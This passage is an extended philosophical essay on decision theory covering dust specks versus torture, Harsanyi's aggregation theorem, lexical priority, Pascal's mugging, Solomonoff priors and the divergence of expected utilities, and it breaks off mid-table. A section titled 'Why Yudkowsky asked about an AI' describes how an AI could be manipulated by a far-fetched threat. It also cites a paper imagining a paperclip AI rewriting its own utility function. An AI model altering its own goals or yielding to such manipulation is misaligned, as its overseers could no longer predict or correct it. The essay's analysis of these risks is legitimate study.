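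The last premise leads back from the lottery to Yudkowsky's puzzle, in which nobody draws lots. One could object that a lottery is fairer than singling somebody out, because it gives everyone an equal chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar worry in 1967. A lottery with more victims can answer this objection. If it picked a googol people instead of one, each person's risk would still be far too small to outweigh a speck, so a googol tortures by lot would be better than the specks. Torturing one particular person, however unfair, is surely no worse than torturing a googol people chosen by lot.

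A more common objection is that although each person's risk is negligible, somebody is certain to be tortured. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves cites work by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that develops this kind of objection to Ex-Ante Pareto. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think you should choose as you would with full information, if you can already tell what that choice would be. So if you would choose the specks once you knew the victim's name, whoever it was, you should also choose them before the draw.

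This objection will persuade only those who already prefer the specks when they know who the victim is. It also seems to give certainty too much importance. Suppose we replaced the single draw with an independent 5 in 3^^^3 chance of torture for each person. There would then be about a 0.7% chance that everyone escaped, so it would no longer be certain that anyone would be tortured. But on average five people would be tortured, which is clearly worse than one certain torture. Each person would still do better to take this risk than to get a speck.

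Some philosophers reject talk of one outcome being better overall than another, so Dougherty gives a similar argument about what we may do. A patient has swallowed a poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. A reliable antidote would save his life but leave the headache. A chancy antidote would almost certainly cure both, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If you may give one patient the chancy antidote, it seems you may also give it to each of a long line of patients, one a day. With enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die while the others lose their headaches. If you may make this result nearly certain, it is hard to see why you may not bring it about directly. Yet most people think it wrong to cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving one life.

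Dougherty finds the conflict perplexing and does not say which judgment to give up. Derek Parfit thought that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not if we will take it very many times. He might therefore allow the chancy antidote for one patient but not for the whole line. But the billionth patient has the same headache and runs the same risk as the first, so refusing him the better treatment would be hard to justify to him.

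### The continuity axiom

Ibrahim Dagher, whom Bentham's Bulldog also quotes, denies that the tiny risk is better for each person. He imagines a world in which one person is tortured and everyone else, more than 3^^^3 people, gets a speck. Dagher would rather have a slightly worse speck for certain than enter that world without knowing who he would be. If he is right about what is good for people, Ex-Ante Pareto supports choosing the specks, because they are then the better prospect for everyone. The main disagreement is over whether any risk of torture is small enough to be worth taking to avoid a speck.

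Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom implies that some risk is. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. According to the axiom, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that:

- getting A with probability p, and C otherwise, is better than getting B for certain;
- getting B for certain is better than getting A with probability q, and C otherwise.

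Let A be no harm, B a speck and C the torture. Hardly anyone would dispute the condition on q, since a speck is better than a 99% chance of torture. The condition on p requires that some nonzero risk of torture, 1 − p, be worth taking to avoid a speck. That risk might be as small as 10^−100. The axiom does not guarantee that a risk of 1 in 3^^^3 is small enough, but if it isn't, the risk will be small enough for some larger number of people.

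Giving torture lexical priority over specks violates the axiom. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* represents such a view with pairs of numbers, using death and headaches as the two harms. The first number measures the serious harm and the second measures the trivial one. We compare the second numbers only if the first are equal, much as we alphabetize words. The table applies this to a risk r of torture.

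| Prospect | Ordinary expected utility | Lexical expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0 | (0, 0) |
| A certain speck | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Probability r of torture, otherwise no harm | −rT | (−r, 0) |

With ordinary utilities, the risk is better than the speck whenever r is below 1/T. With the pairs, the speck is better whenever r is above zero, because −r is less than 0 and the second numbers never matter.

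Someone who uses these pairs can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, including transitivity. The pairs work better than calling torture infinitely bad, because they let her compare different risks of torture. Smith explains that if death had infinite disutility, a doctor would have no reason to prefer a drug with a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient to one with a 20% chance, because both would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

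### What lexical priority forbids

This view forbids any trivial gain that increases the risk of torture. Smith's example is a drive to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache. If death has lexical priority over headaches, even a one-in-100-million chance of a fatal crash rules out the trip, however many headaches it would cure. Bentham's Bulldog points out that you could not scratch an itchy nose if doing so raised your chance of torture by one in a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol). The view also implies that it would be better to cut by 1% the chance that a torture device will spontaneously appear in the next second than to prevent every mild pain in a googol galaxies.

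Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers two ways to avoid such conclusions. One is to apply the priority only to harms that are certain. The torture in Yudkowsky's puzzle is certain, so a person could still choose the specks. But almost nothing in real life is certain, so the priority would hardly ever affect her choices.

The other option is to set a threshold and apply the priority only to risks above it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and two errands each carry a 0.6-in-a-million risk of torture. Each errand may be permissible whether or not you do the other, but doing both is forbidden because the combined risk is about 1.2 in a million. Huemer thinks that if two acts like these are each permissible, doing both should be permissible too.

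*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) defends lexical priorities by ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes, and Smith develops the idea further. This would make the drive to the pharmacy acceptable. But 1 in 3^^^3 is below any threshold anyone is likely to propose, so each person could also ignore the risk in the torture lottery and avoid the speck. A defender who thinks the lottery is better for each person but still prefers the specks overall must give up Ex-Ante Pareto or treat a victim chosen by lot differently from a particular one.

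Another possible reply is that the priority covers only harm we intend. A driver does not intend to kill anyone, so the drive to the pharmacy would be permissible. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. In any case, this reply is about which acts are wrong, whereas the puzzle is about which outcome is worse, and the torture is equally painful whether or not anyone intended it.

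### How Harsanyi's theorem supplies the addition

Expected-utility theory by itself ranks one agent's gambles but does not determine how to combine what is good for different people. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few further assumptions are enough to determine it.

Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed, finite population. The theorem assumes that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that the ranking by how good they are overall does too. It also assumes Ex-Ante Pareto, which links the two kinds of ranking and includes the requirement that prospects equally good for everyone be equally good overall. Harsanyi concludes that overall value is a sum of the individuals' utilities, measured on suitable scales.

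Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people, and the central step works just as well with specks. Consider two ways of using a fair coin:

- Together: on heads Ann and Bob both get a speck, and on tails neither does.
- Separately: on heads only Ann gets a speck, and on tails only Bob does.

Ann has a 50% chance of a speck either way, and so does Bob. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them, and by Ex-Ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Write W for the overall badness of an outcome, with W = 0 if nobody is harmed. Because the overall ranking follows expected utility:

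½ W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½ W(Ann only) + ½ W(Bob only)

W(both) = W(Ann only) + W(Bob only)

If it makes no difference who gets the speck, two specks are twice as bad as one. Repeating the argument one person at a time shows that N specks are N times as bad as one. Continuity implies that the torture is only finitely many times as bad as a speck, so some number of specks is worse than the torture.

This argument reaches the same conclusion as the spectrum argument without a long chain of slightly different harms. It also gives a reason to add up the specks, whereas the simplest argument for torture just assumes we should.

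The proof also shows that someone who refuses to add up harms must sometimes prefer one gamble to another when nobody affected has a reason to. Suppose the nth victim's harm is divided by n². Two specks are then only 1.25 times as bad as one, so the coin toss that harms Ann and Bob together has an expected badness of 0.625, while the one that harms them separately has a badness of 1. The rule therefore favours the first toss, although neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer it.

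One possible justification is equality, since the first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off. Greaves notes that people who value equality in itself have a principled reason to reject Ex-Ante Pareto. They could also prefer the specks because the specks affect everyone equally. But to prefer the specks however many there are, they would have to think that no number of specks could outweigh the inequality of torturing one person.

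Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's sum is a sum of utilities, which need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and another with none have a total of about 3.2. Adding utilities would therefore favour the equal distribution, even though total well-being is the same in both cases. Mongin (1994) argued that at least one of Sen's major objections could be answered. Greaves thinks that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one, which would make the dispute largely verbal. The dispute matters little for the dust specks, because a curve like the square root may change how many specks are as bad as the torture but does not stop the specks from adding up.

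Harsanyi also argued for adding utilities by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and chooses by expected utility. This observer is in the same position as each person in the torture lottery. John Rawls placed people behind a similar veil of ignorance but thought they would choose by maximin, the rule of making the worst possible result as good as it can be, which would lead them to choose the specks. But maximin ignores probabilities, so anyone who followed it in daily life would also stay home rather than take the small risk of a trip to the pharmacy.

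## Pascal's mugging and why utility can outgrow probability

In the torture lottery, each person's risk is 1 in 3^^^3, which is easily small enough to offset how bad the torture would be. Pascal's mugging involves an even larger number, but the probability does not shrink in proportion.

Yudkowsky described the case in *Pascal's Mugging* on 19 October 2007, eleven days before he posted the dust specks. A stranger asks you for five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate 3^^^^3 people and kill them. For this to be true, our world must be a simulation, the machine running it must have room for any finite number of people, and the stranger must be in touch with someone outside. The story is much less likely than its few words suggest, but even if you give it a probability of one in a googol, the expected number of deaths is 3^^^^3 divided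 by a googol, which is far too many to risk for five dollars.

The expected benefit of paying depends on how much it changes the probability of the deaths. If refusing makes them more likely by d, paying saves d × 3^^^^3 lives on average. Some early commenters thought d was zero, since a being with such powers might as well kill the people because you paid. One compared the threat to typing QWERTYUIOP, which might cause countless deaths in a world outside ours but might equally prevent them. Others replied that people do what they say a little more often than the opposite, so the threat must be some evidence of what the stranger will do. Yudkowsky added that an agent who calculated the probability of the deaths if it paid and if it refused would be unlikely to find the two exactly equal. A negative d would be no better, because the agent would then sacrifice almost anything to avoid paying.

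Commenters also restated the threat as 3^^^^3 units of disutility, whatever those consist of. This avoids the questions of whether so many different people could exist and whether the last trillion deaths would be as bad as the first. The restated threat fails only against someone whose disutility has a maximum.

### Infinite and finite stakes

The name alludes to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God from Blaise Pascal's unfinished *Pensées*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs it, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. If p is your probability that God exists, and f is the utility of wagering for God when there is none, the expected utility of wagering is:

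p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

This beats any finite alternative as long as p is above zero.

The infinite reward makes Pascal's argument powerful, but it also causes most of the argument's problems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules out infinite utilities, because no gamble between salvation and nothing would be exactly as good as one dollar. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, or wagering only if you win a million-ticket lottery, has the same expected utility as wagering outright. There are also many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, and when all the rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel out.

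These objections fail against the mugger because his stake is finite. Such a stake is compatible with the continuity axiom, and tossing a coin to decide whether to pay halves the number of lives you can expect to save. Rival stories with finite stakes cancel out only if their expected values are exactly equal.

Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's wager also works with a finite reward. Its audience is finite, so there is a lowest probability among those held by people who give God any chance of existing. If that probability is one in a trillion, a reward a few trillion times larger than the stake is enough to persuade them all.

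### A penalty for long descriptions

One commenter thought that anyone who can imagine 3^^^^3 can also imagine a probability of 1/3^^^^3. Yudkowsky replied that you can't pick a probability to suit the case but have to calculate it by a general method.

The method he had in mind, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, treats each hypothesis as a computer program that generates what the agent observes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis, K, is the length in bits of its shortest program, and its prior probability is about 2^−K. That is the chance of producing one particular K-bit program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes this weight as a complexity penalty in the style of Occam's razor. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that the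 prior also includes every possible explanation, so no computable hypothesis starts with a probability of zero.

The penalty depends only on the program's length, not on how much time or memory it would need. A program that simulates one person needs only a short extra instruction to simulate 3^^^^3 people.

| Shortest description of the threat | Prior probability | Victims needed for one expected death |
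|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 10^−30 | 10^30 |
| 1,000 bits | 10^−301 | 10^301 |
| 1 million bits | 10^−301,030 | 10^301,030 |
| 1 trillion bits | 10^−(301 billion) | 10^(301 billion), still far below 3^^4 |

Suppose the whole story about the Matrix takes 1,000 bits to describe, which gives it a probability of about 1 in 10^301. Dividing 3^^^^3 by 10^301 barely changes its exponent, just as dividing 3^^^3 by 10^80 barely changes that number's exponent, so the expected number of deaths is still 3^^^^3 for all practical purposes. Even a description a trillion bits long would not make a threat to 3^^4 people negligible.

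If you still refused, the stranger could add another arrow. At eight bits per character, this would make his threat about 256 times less probable while raising the stake from 3^^^^3 to 3^^^^^3.

### Expected utilities that do not converge

The problem remains even if no mugger ever appears. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent cares about the outputs. It has tried finitely many inputs and is now considering a new one. De Blanc makes four assumptions:

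- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- It gives each of these functions a probability above zero.
- Some computable rule sets a positive minimum for each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utilities are unbounded, and their absolute values are never below those of some unbounded computable function.

Solomonoff's prior meets the third condition. No program can calculate K in general, but any program that generates a hypothesis sets an upper limit on its K, and therefore a lower limit on its probability.

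The expected utility of the new input is a sum over all the hypotheses, where each term is a hypothesis's probability times the utility of the output it predicts. De Blanc proves that infinitely many of these terms have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge.

To see why, list all programs in order, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the new input. No computable function F can exceed B(n) for every n. If one did, you could write a program that computes its own position on the list, p, and outputs F(p). But then B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F always exceeds B.

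The program that produces B(n) can be turned into a hypothesis that fits all the past results and predicts an output whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. By the third assumption, this hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n), for some computable function q. Since B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value infinitely often. The utilities grow faster than any computable function, including q(n), which limits how fast the probabilities can shrink.

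The sums would fail to converge even with a harsher penalty on long programs. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, gives the example of a prior in which the program at position i on the list has a weight of 2^−i. A 1,000-bit program comes about 10^301 places down the list, so its weight is roughly 2^−(10^301) instead of 2^−1,000.

The 2009 paper extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utilities are unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More experience does not solve the problem, because some hypotheses will have perfectly predicted everything the agent has seen and still predict something extraordinary next. Updating never makes these hypotheses less probable.

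If every policy has an undefined expected utility, the theory cannot recommend paying the mugger, refusing him or doing anything else. This is a different failure from recommending that the agent hand over five dollars.

The 2009 paper assumes that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, as if a person cared about her perceptions of her family instead of the family itself. De Blanc admits that this assumption is questionable. The proof fails without it, though the sums might still diverge for some utility functions. He also suggests excluding some computable environments or using a utility function that no program can calculate, but thinks bounded utility may be the simplest solution.

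### The St Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced a similar problem in 1713, and it needs only a coin. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you $2^n if that takes n tosses. Your expected winnings are:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum eventually exceeds any price for a ticket, so maximising expected money means paying whatever the seller asks. Yet you have a 75% chance of winning $4 or less.

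In 1728, the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed valuing each prize by the square root of the money, which makes the game worth only about $5.83. But larger prizes bring the problem back, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains. A prize of $4^n has a utility of 2^n, so the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is lying about how much money he has. A bank that can pay out at most $2^30, slightly over a billion dollars, offers a game worth only $31. But the bank might be able to keep its promise, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. An agent with unbounded utility who gives this even a one-in-a-googol chance should therefore still pay any finite price.

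The St Petersburg game has infinitely many possible prizes, each of them finite like the mugger's stake. A single threat against 3^^^^3 people has a finite expected disutility, which an agent can compare with five dollars if she considers nothing else, but the St Petersburg game has no finite expected value. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, notes that under standard arithmetic, a 50% chance of playing has the same infinite value as playing for certain. He proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that the 50% chance is worth half as much.

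### Why Yudkowsky asked about an AI

Yudkowsky expected people to laugh at the mugger and keep their money. He was worried about an AI that calculated probabilities using a practical approximation to Solomonoff's method. Such an AI would not detect that its conclusion was absurd unless its programmers had given it a way to. If a philosopher tried the threat on it as a joke, a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives could outweigh the whole Earth in its calculation.

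He also could not say what was wrong with the conclusion. He would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay, but if Solomonoff's method was his standard of good reasoning, he had no other standard for calling its answer wrong. He had discussed a variant with de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006, and still had no satisfactory solution when he published the post.

One commenter thought such an AI would be harmless because it would have to consider every equally complex hypothesis before acting and would never finish. De Blanc's theorem gives this some support, since the full sum does not converge. But an AI that stopped after a limited number of hypotheses would get an answer, and that answer might depend mostly on which far-fetched hypotheses it happened to consider, which could include one supplied by a mugger.

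*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines someone threatening a paperclip-making AI with the destruction of paperclips on a cosmic scale. Even a 10^−12 probability that the threat is real could be enough to make the AI give in, so it might change its utility function to make itself immune. But once someone has made the threat, giving in is the better choice by the AI's current utility function. Its reason for changing would have to be that fewer people threaten an agent that will refuse, as in the blackmail cases.

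### Naming the probability before the prize

Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, uses an offer instead of a threat. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this makes the mugging harder to escape. An agent committed to ignoring all blackmail can refuse Yudkowsky's stranger, but that commitment doesn't cover the trade Bostrom's mugger proposes.

The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet. It contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, who considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000. The mugger promises to come back tomorrow with ten times the money. Pascal refuses because he gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.

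Next, the mugger says he has magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before he names the prize, which is 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one day, so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to accept a single probability for every promise the mugger could make. Whatever probability Pascal gives, the mugger can outweigh it by promising more days than its reciprocal. If Pascal had waited to hear the prize, he could have given larger promises a lower probability, as he did with the 20,000 livres. As long as his probability for a promise of N days stays below 1/N, no single promise is worth his wallet.

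Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who tries this. He puts the probability of receiving x promised days at:

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Every promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x, which makes the whole deal worth about two billionths of a day.

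The mugger answers that whenever he promises x days, another 2^x muggers silently promise the same. The 2^x cancels Pascal's 1/2^x and leaves a sum whose terms are x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)). These terms approach one millionth instead of zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal divides this sum by 1,000 quadrillion because he finds the new story so ridiculous, but it still grows without limit. He could choose probabilities that fall faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to avoid paying.

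An agent with Solomonoff's prior doesn't have that choice. It already assigns probabilities far above 1/N to promises with short descriptions, such as 3^^^^3 days, so it would pay even if the mugger named his prize first.

Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St Petersburg game, which requires a coin and a bank that looks able to pay. The mugging requires only a slight chance that the mugger will keep his promise. Hájek and Jackson write "don't wait to be mugged", because anyone you pass might secretly have the same powers, even without saying so.

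### A mugging without magic

Balfour's 2021 dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces magic with estimates from research on humanity's future. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. If it supports a billion people at a time and each lives about a century, there could be ten quadrillion future lives.

The stranger says a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes the beer also develops vaccines, and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on at its vaccine plant. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story a probability of one in a million. The whole story then has a probability of one in a quadrillion, so the pint saves ten lives on average.

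Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, this is still 2,000 days (the dialogue gives 200), so he buys the pint.

The stranger warns Pascal that every other decision will now be a mugging too. Driving to one shop takes Pascal past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader slightly more aggressive. He hopes that such possibilities cancel out, but the stranger answers that they are unlikely to cancel exactly. By Pascal's estimate, humanity's survival is worth about 10^14 expected lives. If one route increases the risk of extinction by 10^−18, avoiding it is worth two days of somebody's life, which probably matters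 more than any difference in the groceries.

Balfour's version is easier to resist in one respect, because the stake is only 10^16 lives. Someone who thought the brewery story had a probability of 10^−30 could ignore it, but even a probability that low would not justify ignoring a threat to 3^^^^3 people. Balfour's version is also harder to dismiss in one way, because Pascal can be sure that the stranger is lying about the brewery and still have to wonder which road is safer for humanity.

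## Answers that lower or ignore the probability

An agent with unbounded utilities can refuse the mugger if the probability that he is telling the truth is low enough to offset the stake, or if she has a good reason to ignore that possibility when calculating expected utility. Both approaches leave the rest of expected-utility reasoning mostly unchanged.

### A penalty for influence over others

Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of the mugger's story should fall in proportion to the number of people you could supposedly save, because hardly anyone can be in a position to save so many. Yudkowsky develops the idea in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and calls it a leverage penalty.

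The argument depends on counting. Suppose that at most ten decisions can settle a person's fate, and that at most ten people can be responsible for each. Among X people there are then at most 100X pairings of a person with someone who settles her fate. Anyone who settles the fates of all X people uses up X of these pairings, so at most 100 people can be in that position. Before you know anything about who you are, your chance of being one of them is at most 100/X. The number of lives you can expect to save is then at most:

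(100 / X) × X = 100

The size of the stake cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by adding arrows.

Saving a hundred lives for five dollars would still be a bargain, however, and so would saving one. Yudkowsky imagines someone who assigns the mugger's claim a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3, works out that five dollars will save one life on average, and starts to haggle. The mugger agrees to save 3^^^3/500 people for a penny. The buyer happily accepts, because the probability of that is 500/3^^^3, so the penny also saves one life on average.

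Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, its probability is at most about 10^−301 × 100/X, and paying him saves at most 10^−299 of a life in expectation. Under the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N people, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 people and so on would each add one expected life, making the total infinite. Adding the complexity penalty should shrink these contributions fast enough for expected utility to converge.

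Hanson counts people, so his argument does not directly cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky suggests counting the nodes of a causal graph instead. A life of 3^^^3 days contains a huge number of nodes, and few nodes can have a unique influence on so many others. It is less clear how this would help against a mugger who threatens one victim with a single pain 3^^^^3 times as bad as torture, unless such a pain requires correspondingly many nodes.

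### Evidence that could never be enough

The title *Pascal's Muggle* refers to someone who applies the leverage penalty too stubbornly. A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100). You refuse because you put the probability that you can help so many people at about one in a googolplex. He then tears open the sky, and everyone in the street starts screaming. You still refuse, because no human could see enough evidence to overcome such a low prior.

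The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To make a one-in-a-googolplex claim as likely as not, you would need a ratio of about a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky's very generous limit on the evidence a brain could take in over a century is 10^(10^26) to one. Long before that point, it would be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the whole experience than that the claim was true.

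The same problem arises without a mugger. In Yudkowsky's second example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, and anyone alive today could affect whether that happens. A colleague who applies the leverage penalty must reject the equations however well they fit the data.

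The penalty doesn't cause this problem in a universe the size ours seems to be. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within our reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior would take 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain about a million bits a second, so looking around the room is enough if your experiences are ones that only people on Earth have.

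Even for larger stakes, the penalty may lead to more sensible behaviour than the Muggle's. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. Updating raises the probability of his saving 3^^^3 people from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3, and the expected benefit of paying is then:

(10^9 / 3^^^3) × 3^^^3 = a billion lives

So you should pay, for the same reason you should take the physicist's equations seriously in your plans. The value of paying depends on how good the evidence is, not on how many lives the mugger mentions. But you would hand over the five dollars while still practically certain that he was lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious, and it is odd to be that certain while looking at a hole in the sky.

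He himself would decide that his prior had been wrong. Someone with well-calibrated probabilities should almost never see strong evidence for a claim she had picked out in advance and given a probability of 10^−100. If she does, he thinks she should question both the evidence and the reasoning behind that number, instead of just updating to 10^−90.

The mugger replies that if a torn sky would convince you, you can imagine seeing it now and work backwards to your present probability. The evidence could not be stronger than 10^(10^26) to one, so that probability must be at least about 10^−(10^26), which is far too high to justify ignoring 3^^^3 lives. Yudkowsky concedes that refusing is incoherent. He defends it by arguing that people lack the computing power to see everything their own assumptions imply, so they may discover that a prior was mistaken only when something forces them to re-examine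 it. This is a reasonable account of how people change their minds, but it is not yet a rule anyone could program, and Yudkowsky called the problem wide open.

*Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) dismisses the leverage penalty as "a crude hack" and recommends looking at incentives instead. Paying people for wild stories encourages others to tell them, but someone who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars. On this view, you should refuse before the sky opens and pay afterwards. A commenter on the reply objected that without a leverage penalty, these real-world incentives are negligible compared with a small chance of saving a googolplex of lives.

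*what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, also defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying. It concedes that lower priors for large stakes would not rule out every long-shot gamble, because a bet on a merely large prize may still have a tiny chance of success and a high expected value.

### Opposite possibilities that cancel

Hiller and Hasan end their dialogue with an answer that requires no special penalty. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's companions might be so pleased by a refusal that she gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for nothing. This seems no less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the stranger concludes that the two possibilities cancel out, as rival gods do in a standard objection to Pascal's wager.

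Under Hiller and Hasan's rule, you may ignore a far-fetched possibility once you notice an equally likely and equally valuable one that you had left out and that favors the opposite choice. If the mugger has raised a series of possibilities, you must be able to match them one to one with another series. They think the mugger's trick is to draw attention to what might follow from paying, but not to what might follow from refusing.

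The rule doesn't allow Pascal to ignore small risks in general. A single car journey has a slight chance of making climate change worse and an even slighter chance of making it better, so he should count the difference. He should also step back if he thinks the mugger may hit him. The mugger could divide that danger into countless tiny ones, such as a blow in ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second, or in ten seconds and two quadrillionths. But moving away makes each of these less likely, so opposite possibilities don't cancel them.

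The chance of a reward for paying may not exactly cancel the chance of the same reward for refusing. In Bostrom's version, the mugger's promise is worth 100 happy days on average and Pascal's wallet is worth one. If the chance of the reward is 2% lower for refusing, then refusing is worth 98 expected days plus one for the wallet, and he should pay. With a stake of 3^^^^3 lives, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in 3^^^^3.

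Yudkowsky thought this unlikely in 2007. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he adds that even if saving and killing 3^^^3 people had started out equally likely, the mugger's promise to save them would make the two probabilities unequal.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the offer is evidence against the mugger having the powers he claims. Suppose one in a thousand ordinary swindlers would make such an offer, but only one in a million beings with unlimited powers would. Hearing the offer then makes it about a thousand times less likely that the mugger has such powers. This is a good reason to think he is lying, but it doesn't restore the balance between paying and refusing. That balance depends on whether he would favour people who pay if he did have the powers. If he would, even slightly, the stake multiplies that difference too.

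Their other reply is that Pascal has no reason to think either set of possibilities is better overall, even if one of them is. The stranger admits that if Pascal had such a reason, perhaps he should pay. This reply seems fair for a person who can make only rough guesses. It does not help the kind of agent Yudkowsky was worried about, which calculates its probabilities from a fixed prior, because its totals for the two sets will almost certainly differ.

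In addition, a one-to-one matching between two infinite series of benefits does not show that they are equally good, unless there is some reason to prefer that matching to the others. Suppose paying and refusing each have infinitely many far-fetched benefits, each adding one expected day. If you match the first benefit of paying with the first of refusing, the second with the second and so on, nothing is left over. If you instead match the second benefit of paying with the first of refusing, the third with the second and so on, every benefit of refusing still has a partner, but the first benefit of paying is left over, so paying is one day ahead.

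### Ignoring small probabilities

A simpler answer is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for the St Petersburg game, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational agents may ignore such probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that they must.

The simplest version of the rule is to choose a threshold, discard every outcome whose probability is below it, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and maximise expected utility. The probability that the mugger's story is true falls below any reasonable threshold, so paying him just loses five dollars.

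In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) reports several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a man of 56 would die within a day, because sensible people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 tails in a row, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones. In the St Petersburg game, only the first 13 prizes count under Buffon's threshold, so a ticket is worth about $13, compared with about $50 under Monton's.

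The rule can fail when a lottery has many different outcomes. Suppose your threshold is one in a million and someone gives you a ticket in a lottery with ten million tickets, where ticket number n wins a million dollars plus n cents. You are certain to become a millionaire, but each prize has a probability of only one in ten million, so under the rule you ignore them all. Rescaling the remaining probabilities would then mean dividing by their sum, which is zero.

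An obvious repair is to group similar outcomes before applying the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* (2025) shows why this needs care. With a threshold of one in a million, compare a sure gain of 1 unit of utility with these two gambles:

| Gamble | First prize | Second prize | Expected utility after grouping the prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million units, probability 1 in 1.5 million | 1 unit, probability 1 in 1.5 million | about 6.7 |
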